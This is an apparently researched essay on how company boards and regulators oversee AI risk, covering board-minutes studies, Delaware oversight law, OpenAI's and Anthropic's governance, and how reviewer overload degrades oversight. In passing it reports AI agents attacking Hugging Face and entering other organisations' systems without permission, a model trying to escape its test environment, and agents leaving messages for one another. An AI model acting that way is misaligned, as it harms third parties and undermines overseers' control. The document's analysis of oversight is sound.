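Reformers have mostly tried to make boards more independent. Their proposals include more independent directors, smaller boards, a separate chair and chief executive, and mandatory committees (Hambrick, Misangyi and Park, 2015). An independent chair can put AI safety on the agenda against the chief executive's wishes, but management will probably still write the briefing paper for the board. To get information that doesn't come through management, directors have to hire their own advisers or speak to safety staff without the chief executive present.

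The problem gets worse when the business is hard to understand. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) uses a theoretical model to show that chief executives may be able to protect their positions by choosing "complex" projects, about which they know much more than the board. Managers of frontier AI companies have that advantage even if they don't seek it. In the same model, new rules to strengthen a board's compliance role can do harm in the companies with the worst conflicts between managers and shareholders. Because these results are theoretical, they don't show how often either effect occurs in practice.

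### What board minutes show

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011; published in a finance journal in 2013) provides the best evidence from inside boardrooms. It uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies, an unusual group because the government owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, over one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items, about six per meeting, by subject, by whether directors made a decision or only heard an update, and by how they voted.

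In the average company, 67 per cent of board agenda items were about supervising management, and 61 per cent were updates that needed no decision. Strategy accounted for 1 per cent of items. Managers gave directors more than one option in 1 per cent of decisions. Directors rejected the chief executive's proposal, completely or in part, 2.5 per cent of the time.

The first figure probably overstates how much supervising the directors did. The supervisory category included formalities such as approving the last meeting's minutes and choosing a chair for the current one. Schwartz-Ziv also counted items rather than the time spent on them, so a routine approval counted the same as a two-hour argument.

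Votes understate disagreement. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts to the proposed budget. One board did not approve the budget and demanded a new one. At the other, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors gave in, so only the first dispute appears in the voting figures. Directors also asked for more information on 8 per cent of items and took some initiative on 8.1 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

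The minutes also show how managers can control what a board knows. One chief executive chose the company's new strategic partner, then presented the choice to the directors as an update. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another stopped giving the board operating figures as those figures got worse. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job, and he eventually left for another company. An AI company's managers could likewise stop reporting the results of a safety test that their models had begun to fail. Directors are more likely to notice if they have asked to see the same results at every meeting.

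These companies differ from AI developers in that their directors earned a fixed fee of $185 to $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on how the company performed. The minutes also leave out private conversations between directors and the chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reply that the boards were similar in size and composition to those of listed companies, and that American directors had described much the same behaviour in interviews.

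Israeli law barred the chief executives in this sample from chairing the board, or even sitting on it. Many American chief executives do chair their boards, an arrangement called CEO duality. Tuggle and Sirmon (2010), in *Commanding board of director attention*, analysed hundreds of board meeting transcripts to see how much of the discussion went to monitoring management. Directors monitored more when the company did worse than before, and less when it did better or when the chief executive chaired the board. One possible reason for the effect of duality is that a chief executive who chairs the board can steer discussion away from monitoring. But boards may also be more willing to appoint a chief executive they already trust as chair, and monitor that person less because of that trust.

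Directors who wait for bad financial results before looking closely at management could be least watchful when an AI developer's models are most dangerous. The same abilities that create the risk also attract customers, so sales may be growing fastest just as the models become more dangerous.

The evidence on board size is mixed. Reformers favour smaller boards because each director feels more responsible, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that larger boards were more likely to request information or updates. They were also less likely to vote unanimously or to agree to the chief executive's proposal. The disagreement might reflect poor coordination, but a company that wants its directors to challenge management may not mind it.

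### What Delaware law requires directors to watch

Directors have a duty to oversee their company, and shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. The duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about the company's compliance with the law reaches them. He also thought a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

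Delaware's Supreme Court later set out two ways to win such a claim. Plaintiffs can show that directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that the directors had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Either way, plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

Plaintiffs sue on behalf of the company, so they have to identify harm to the company, such as a fine or lost sales. They usually also have to give specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. They must do this before they can question anyone under oath, and many claims fail at this point.

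*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it harder for directors to rely on management's own safety procedures. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had safety manuals and regular inspections, and its managers had received alarming test results. But according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers passed on some favourable reports but not the worrying ones. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

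In 2021, another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee handled risk in general, but no committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board did not discuss it regularly. The complaint also alleged that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case could therefore proceed on both grounds for a *Caremark* claim. It settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid rather than the directors.

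No court appears to have applied *Caremark* to AI safety yet. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a plaintiff could argue that safe models are as essential to them as clean factories were to Blue Bell. The claim would be stronger if the company had broken a law, because most successful cases have involved legal violations. Besides setting fines, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act could therefore expose directors to *Caremark* claims if they fail to oversee the company's compliance.

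A cybersecurity case suggests that such a claim would still be difficult. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had broken into its product and used it to enter many of its customers' systems. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and the judge did not consider their poor reporting to the full board evidence of bad faith. An AI company with a safety committee that rarely meets might have a similar defence.

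### Records and scrutiny

Critics often say that *Caremark* encourages boards to create records instead of examining risks. Shareholders can ask to see minutes and board papers before they sue, and a 2025 change to Delaware law mostly limits them to such formal documents. If the minutes never mention safety, a judge may infer that directors never discussed it. A board could protect itself by adding a ten-minute safety item to every agenda and filing a consultant's slides, even if no director asked a question.

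Written records can also count against directors. A memo warning that a model tried to escape its test environment would help the defense of directors who acted on it, but would be evidence of bad faith if they knowingly did nothing. A nervous manager might therefore give the warning by phone, which makes it easier to forget and harder for directors who weren't on the call to learn about.

The criticism is plausible, but testing it properly would require board minutes from before and after *Marchand*, to see whether directors began asking more questions or merely listened to more updates. Records also have some value in themselves. Blue Bell's directors could not have questioned test results that nobody showed them, and a standing item on food safety would at least have obliged a manager to prepare a report. The threat of a lawsuit probably does more to get a subject onto the agenda than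 to make directors discuss it well.

### What directors report about AI

Surveys suggest that many boards have spent time on AI but have done less to organise their oversight of it. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body that also trains directors, asked public company directors what their boards had done about AI. The table gives some results from its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025).

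| What the board had done | Share of 146 respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% |
| Set aside time in committee meetings | 49% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Put AI oversight in committee charters | 27% |
| Had an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% |

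The last row represents only nine respondents. Without agreed metrics, managers can choose which figures to show the board each time, as the Israeli chief executive did when he left out the bad ones. The full sample is also small, so the 62 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if NACD had chosen respondents at random. Directors who care about AI may have been more willing to answer, and a board that held one discussion also counts the same as one that held ten.

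Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, conducted in the last quarter of 2025. Protiviti, a technology and risk consultancy, ran it with BoardProspects, a recruitment service for directors. About a quarter of respondents said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. The figure was 63 per cent at organisations reporting high returns on their AI investments and 13 per cent at those reporting low returns. Board Agenda, a trade magazine, adds that almost half of the low-return group rarely discussed AI or did so only when management raised it.

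Protiviti presents the gap as a sign that regular board oversight distinguishes the leaders in AI. But companies that already earn a lot from AI have more reason to discuss it. The same people reported their companies' returns and their boards' habits, so an enthusiastic respondent might have exaggerated both.

A third factor, such as how central AI is to a company's business, could produce the whole gap. Suppose AI is central to 30 companies out of 100. Of those 30, 80 per cent discuss it at every meeting and 80 per cent earn high returns. For the other 70, both figures are 10 per cent. Within each group, discussing AI has no effect on returns. About 64 per cent of high-return companies would still discuss AI at every meeting, compared with 16 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, but they come close to Protiviti's results. A better test would follow companies over time and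 check whether returns rose after their boards began discussing AI more often.

In any case, higher returns would not show that boards were managing AI's risks. Most of the companies in these surveys use AI in their business, and their boards might spend their time on AI discussing productivity, data protection or jobs. The surveys offer little evidence about the few boards that oversee the development of frontier models.

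### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

OpenAI's board had unusual power over the company's chief executive in 2023, but its members and the company's later leaders have disagreed about how much the board knew. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

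Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Toner, Altman also hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She thought this made it almost impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked. She also accused Altman of lying to the board in some cases.

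Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review of more than 30,000 documents by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. In an article with another director, Larry Summers, Taylor described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for months. OpenAI had also said that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund.

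Some of these claims are compatible. WilmerHale's conclusion about why the directors dismissed Altman does not show whether they had received accurate information about safety. Taylor and Summers explained why ChatGPT had looked like a minor release, which could also explain why nobody thought to tell the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind either side's account.

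The dispute over ChatGPT also shows a weakness in any rule that managers must tell the board about "major" releases. Managers have to decide whether a release is major before it happens, and they may be badly wrong about its effects. A board could reduce this problem by asking for a brief list of all planned releases and choosing for itself which ones to examine.

### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

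OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first but left in September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release.

The committee's position grew stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can demand further safeguards or stop a release even if the model satisfies the company's capability thresholds. Kolter could attend the company's board meetings as an observer, which gave him access to information without direct responsibility for the company's profits.

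These rules address some of Toner's complaints, and Kolter is better able than most directors to judge a technical report. But the committee still gets much of its information in briefings from the people it oversees. Outsiders also know little about how it uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined, because the committee's proceedings were confidential, to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one.

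At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust influences oversight mainly by choosing directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's founding terms let them elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both had run large technology companies, but neither was known for work on AI safety.

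The trustees therefore have less direct control over a particular model than OpenAI's committee does. They could choose a director who insists on seeing every test result, but that director would have to persuade the rest of the board to act. Anthropic must give the trustees notice of some important decisions, and its 2024 safety policy required the board to consult them before changing the policy. Their independence is also limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without their consent. Anthropic did not disclose the size of that majority when it announced the trust in 2023.

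### The board committee in the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could give other AI companies a similar committee. The accord has four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the staff who operate the controls should report to the committee, as should the company's own auditors and the outside ones, and the committee should make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

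Directors would depend less on the chief executive if an external auditor reported directly to the board. If auditors also used common tests, directors could compare their company with others. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a single auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and directors without technical knowledge might not notice.

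The voluntary accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A committee's independence may mean less at some companies, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and even a director with no other ties to management could lose their seat after opposing him.

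On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to create their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, the same day that minimum standards for internal controls are due. A committee that meets on time may therefore see unfinished standards and little work from an auditor hired only weeks earlier. Its second and third meetings will be better evidence of whether directors are giving the subject regular attention.

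Nvidia's board announced a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, while lawmakers were investigating how the company's chips had reached China. The committee has three members and will meet at least four times a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026). The company's existing security and trade compliance teams will report to it. Outside pressure seems to have moved the subject up the board's agenda, though the directors may have started planning the committee before the investigation became public.

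### What is public about boards in the 2026 incidents

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have published a detailed account of what its directors did about that year's incidents. OpenAI has described how its staff discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, but has not said when the Safety and Security Committee heard about it. It is also unclear whether the committee reviewed Astra before its release or had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, but outsiders do not know whether its directors had seen warnings beforehand.

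OpenAI's directors may have been heavily involved in the pauses in training and kept quiet about it, since the prospect of lawsuits gives boards a reason to stay silent. The pauses delayed work on the company's most valuable products, so it would be surprising if the board had heard nothing about them. But approving a pause that managers had proposed would be a much smaller role than asking for one.

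By then, directors should also have been receiving the quarterly briefings on employees' safety concerns that SB 53 requires. If employees reported problems with the agents' test environments in the first half of the year, directors should have heard about them before the July attack. These briefings are also confidential.

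## What overload does to oversight

Safety reports to directors, incident reports to the EU AI Office and warnings to a Senate committee are of little use if the recipients have no time to read them. Each new reporting duty adds to somebody's workload, and people with too much to review start to review it differently.

### How a backlog builds

Suppose a team of investigators can close ten cases a month on average. In the standard single-server model of a queue, cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. If λ cases arrive each month and the team can close μ, the average time in months from a case's arrival to its closure is

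*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Cases arriving per month | Share of the team's time in use | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5, the workload grows by 19 per cent but the average time per case quadruples. A team that is busy 95 per cent of the time has few quiet weeks in which to catch up, unlike one that is busy 80 per cent of the time. Delays therefore become serious some time before the team is overloaded in the strict sense of receiving more work than it can examine to its usual standard.

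A short surge can also leave a backlog that lasts much longer than the surge itself. If a team can close about ten cases a month and 14 arrive each month for three months after an incident, the backlog grows by about 12. If arrivals then settle at nine a month, the team clears only one old case a month and needs a year to catch up.

Such delays matter for frontier models. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might have reached the Critical level. A regulator with a two-month queue would have finished reviewing that warning about a month after the release.

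In the model, the team keeps reviewing every case as carefully as before, but real teams under pressure may shorten their reviews or skip some cases.

### Staff, experts and reading time

Congress has fewer committee staff than it had a generation ago. House committees employed roughly 2,100 people in 1993 but only about 1,250 in 1995, after a new Republican majority made cuts. The number was still close to 1,200 in 2015. Those staff cover every subject that comes before the House.

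In 1995 Congress also stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Since the 1970s the office had produced some 750 reports to help committees understand technical subjects. Its critics thought it duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, since a major study could take two years. The complaint about speed would apply to AI too, because a two-year study of AI agents begun in July 2024 would have come out in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

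Several bodies now share the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the GAO, Congress's audit office, set up a science and technology team and planned to give it about 70 staff at first and up to 140 later. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and fellowship programmes such as TechCongress lend technologists to congressional offices, usually for about a year. A 2019 House proposal to restart the office with $6 million failed.

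The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than its duties. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later counted just over 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities. In 2026 the Commission reported more than 140 staff, about the number planned two years earlier. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). If ten companies build models with systemic risk, the unit has about four staff members per company.

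Some of the enforcement powers that the office gained on 2 August 2026 take a lot of labour, such as getting access to a model and evaluating it. New transparency rules began to apply on the same day, though legislators postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models had 71 people between them and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. That would make 111. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

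The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures are hard to compare with the EU's because neither body has to investigate companies or defend fines in court.

Corporate directors have even less time. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors in the late 2010s found that directors of American public companies spent about 245 hours a year on each board. A director who gave AI safety a tenth of that time would have about 25 hours. Some developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards, have become much longer. Anthropic's ran to 42 pages for Claude 3 in March 2024, about 120 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6 in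 February 2026. At three minutes a page, reading two 200-page documents would take 20 of the director's 25 hours. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both about 60 pages, so length is partly a company's choice, though a longer card may contain the most important test result.

### Patent examiners with less time

No study appears to have measured what overload does to AI oversight, but researchers have measured its effects elsewhere. One of the largest studies concerns the US Patent Office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. They get more time for applications in complex fields such as AI, but each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts their allowance by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

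In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners as they were promoted, using more than a million applications that the patent office finished processing between 2002 and 2012. Across the range of grades they studied, the time allowed per application fell by about half, and the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

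Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so senior examiners do not grant more patents simply because they get better inventions. They might still grant more because of experience or confidence rather than shorter review time. Some promotions raise an examiner's pay without cutting review time, which helps to separate the effect of time from the effect of seniority.

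Many of the extra patents were probably mistakes. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are especially slow to prepare. The patents they granted were also less likely to have succeeded at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application.

The errors ran in one direction because the law treats an application as valid unless the examiner can explain why it isn't. An examiner who runs out of time therefore has to grant the patent. AI developers are in a similar position to patent applicants, since neither American law nor the EU's AI Act generally makes them wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Overloaded regulators would therefore tend to let dangerous models through. If developers needed a license before release, a shortage of reviewers would instead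 delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to AI oversight. Patent examiners decide thousands of fairly similar cases under settled rules, while the EU AI Office deals with a handful of companies and may spend months on a single model.

### Financial regulators in busy periods

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, review companies' annual reports and send comment letters about faults. More than 70 per cent of companies end their financial year in December, so most of the reports arrive at about the same time. Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, compared the letters sent to these companies with those sent to companies whose years end in other months. Their sample had 26,620 annual observations from 2005 to 2013, 28 per cent of which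 involved a letter.

In the busy season, the SEC was 1.56 per cent less likely to send a typical company a letter, and its letters took longer. Those letters were more likely to concern revenue accounting or to make a company correct its accounts. Gunny and Hermis conclude that the staff concentrated on the worst cases. But if staff normally send 100 letters, four of them about serious errors, and then drop 20 about minor points, the share about serious errors rises from 4 to 5 per cent even though there are still only four.

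Gunny and Hermis also looked for errors that the SEC had missed. Among companies the agency had probably reviewed, those with December year-ends were not significantly more likely to correct their accounts later without SEC prompting. This is fairly reassuring, though some accounting errors never come to light. The study's findings also depend on statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, companies with December year-ends received more letters, apparently because they tend to be larger and the SEC gives large companies priority.

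The SEC reviews companies' annual reports as well as documents for share offerings and acquisitions, which come in unpredictable waves. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) found that the SEC's letters about annual reports were of lower quality during unusually large waves. Investors also had less equal access to information about the companies after those annual report reviews ended.

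The two studies measured quality differently, so comparing them is not a reliable test of whether planning helps. It plausibly does, since a former SEC employee told Gunny and Hermis that the offices hire temporary staff for the busy season. AI regulators are more likely to face unexpected waves of work, because attacks by AI agents and sudden releases of new models don't happen on a schedule.

### Distracted directors

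Directors who sit on several boards have less time for each. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large American industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a board busy if at least half its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards had a ratio of market value to book value of assets about 0.04 lower than other companies, and a return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower. Their boards were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. However, when they measured busyness by the average number of directorships per outside director, Fich and Shivdasani found no significant link with market value.

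Busy directors may be unusually talented, which would hide some of the harm done by their busyness. *Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) gets round this problem by studying 633 director deaths between 1988 and 2007. When a director of company A dies, colleagues on the same committee have to take over some of the work, which leaves them less time for their seats on company B's board. After sudden deaths, company B's shares fell by an average of 1.55 per cent. The shares barely moved where the surviving director had not shared a committee with the person who died. The difference between the two groups was 1.74 percentage points.

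Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may misjudge how well a board is working. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' accounts became less reliable and their chief executives took more from the companies for themselves.

*How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) covers a wider set of distractions, including illness, major awards and trouble at another company. In a typical year between 2000 and 2013, these affected about 22 per cent of independent directors at the large and medium-sized American companies in the study. Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. When the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation, the typical company's return on assets fell by 2.9 per cent of its usual level.

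Renjie and Verwijmeren found in *Director Attention and Firm Value* that companies with distracted directors tended to become inactive. At an AI developer, less board oversight could instead let managers release models faster. Investors might welcome that, but profits and share prices are poor measures of public safety.

Masulis and Zhang found that the quality of a company's accounts suffered mainly when distracted directors sat on its audit committee. An AI company's safety committee may similarly depend on one or two members who can judge a technical report. If those members are ill or busy elsewhere, the rest of the board may not be able to replace them.

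### What triage misses

An overloaded office can use triage, a quick first sorting that decides which cases get a full review. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 incident reports in a year, ten of them grave. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the grave reports but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The regulator then gives 108 reports a full review, nine of them grave, and misses one grave report.

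The filter has cut the reading by 89 per cent, but only one in twelve of the reports that reach the reviewers is grave. If the reviewers have time for only 50 of the 108 and choose at random, they will find about four of the ten grave reports.

A stricter filter might then do better, even though it misses more grave reports. Suppose it catches only 70 per cent of them but wrongly flags just 3 per cent of the rest. It passes about 37 reports, the reviewers read them all, and they find seven grave ones. The best filter depends on how many reports the reviewers can read. If they could read 108, the original filter would be better, because they would find nine grave ones.

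Broader reporting duties can also make the filter less useful. If companies start sending 5,000 reports to protect themselves, but the number of grave ones stays at ten, the original filter passes 508 reports, of which only one in 56 is grave.

These calculations treat each grave report as equally easy to catch, but a filter based on past incidents will probably miss new kinds of harm. In early 2026, for example, a filter built around data leaks and faulty medical advice might have rejected a report that AI agents were leaving messages for one another.

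### Reducing the load

Adding staff is the remedy with the best evidence. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the Patent Office's grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Where delay is the main problem, even a small increase in staff can greatly shorten waits. If 9.5 cases arrive a month and a team hires enough people to close 11 a month instead of ten, the average time per case falls from two months to about 20 days.

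Hiring takes time, and new staff need training from the people who are trying to clear the backlog. Governments also compete for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more. Specialists who join from a developer may understand its models well but be reluctant to act against former colleagues.

An agency can also reduce the number of cases it receives. In a policy proposal, Frakes and Wasserman recommended limiting repeat applications for the same invention as well as giving examiners more time. AI regulators could agree to accept the same incident report, so that staff in Brussels and California do not each have to ask the company for the same facts.

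Standard report formats would help reviewers find a result quickly and compare it with the previous model's. They require little further work once regulators have agreed on them, but there is little direct evidence of how much time they save. The SEC already receives annual reports in a standard form, and its letters were still slower to arrive during the busy season. A standard format can also lead companies to answer only the listed questions. A blank section for anything unusual would reduce this risk if reviewers read it.

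Outside auditors can take over some of the checking, and there are signs that this works in finance. Gunny and Hermis found that companies with large, well-known auditors were less likely to receive an SEC letter, and that the letters they did receive were less likely to lead to corrected accounts. This may be because better-run companies choose better auditors. Auditors can also be overloaded. A 2012 study by Lopez and Peters, which Gunny and Hermis cite, found that audit quality was lower when auditors were busy.

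AI auditing could run into that problem quickly. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the EU AI Office's staff. The White House announced that six companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026. If they all do, they may draw specialists away from the regulators. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them.

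Scheduled reviews are less of a burden because they mainly change when the work arrives. In the queue model, much of the delay comes from irregular arrivals. If 9.5 cases a month arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a month, no case would wait and the team would close each in about three days. Regulators could get part of this benefit by giving companies different reporting dates. Under the White House accord, by contrast, all the companies' board committees aim to review compliance by the same date, 31 January 2027. Incidents can't be scheduled, though, and a regulator that fills its whole calendar with routine reviews has nobody free when one happens.

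Many directors already use AI tools to reduce their reading. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of American public companies. In the previous six months, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work, and about 30 per cent had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials. More than half said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI. The magazine ran the survey with the research institute of Diligent, which sells software to boards.

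Companies may not know how common this is. In *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a Deloitte survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all. Neither survey tested whether directors who read summaries notice more problems or fewer.

Summarising is a form of triage and, like other triage, it can miss something important. A tool that cuts a 200-page system card to two pages has to omit nearly everything, possibly including the paragraph where testers say they could not rule out sabotage. A model may also be a poor choice for summarising safety tests of itself or a closely related model.

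Shared summaries also create a risk that every director will miss the same warning. Suppose five directors each read the full paper in a hurry, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing a warning. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 99 per cent. If all five instead read the same summary, which has a 90 per cent chance of including the warning, the chance that any of them sees it is at most 90 per cent. A board could get much of the benefit of both methods by circulating the summary and asking one director, in rotation, to read the whole paper.

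## Whether attention to one AI risk takes it from another

People who work on AI have argued since at least 2023 about whether AI risks take time mainly from one another or from everything else. A committee that spends a morning on cyberattacks by AI agents can't spend that morning on biased hiring software, but it might otherwise have spent it on highways. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

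### The two positions

Critics of the extinction warnings think the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* in 2023 that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that year that talk of extinction diverts resources and legislative attention. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, the editors of *Nature* and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made related arguments. Their reasons differed, since Clegg worked for one of the companies that Gebru wanted governments to restrain.

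Some versions of the argument are milder. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but that both utopian and apocalyptic claims avoid the question of who is responsible for AI. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, in Noema, adds that work on present problems could also help prevent a later catastrophe.

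*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), sets out the argument's premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction distracts from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Only the fourth effect directly concerns how an oversight body uses its time. Swoboda and colleagues find the first effect unproven. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They also point out that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics and others with no stake in an AI company. One co-author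 works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

On the other side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should assume one AI worry does not distract from another unless someone shows that it does. Complements are things people want more of together, such as printers and ink. An essay in TIME offers one reason for this view: the same measures can reduce several risks. Independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could also catch an AI system that was evading human control. This is a good argument for audits, but an auditor with 40 hours still has to divide them among the tests.

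### What each position predicts

The two positions disagree about what happens to one AI risk when another gains attention. Let Δ*A* be the extra hours that a body gives to the risk in the news, and Δ*B* the change in its hours on another AI risk. The rate of displacement is

*d* = −Δ*B* / Δ*A*

If *d* is 1, every extra hour spent on one AI risk comes from the other. If *d* is 0, none does, and if *d* is negative, both risks gain time. Suppose a committee has 100 hours, and a scare raises its time on catastrophic AI risks from 10 hours to 20. These invented figures show three possible results.

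| | Catastrophic AI risks | Present AI harms | Other business | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 10 | 15 | 75 | |
| Full displacement | 20 | 5 | 75 | 1 |
| Everything else shrinks evenly | 20 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 0.17 |
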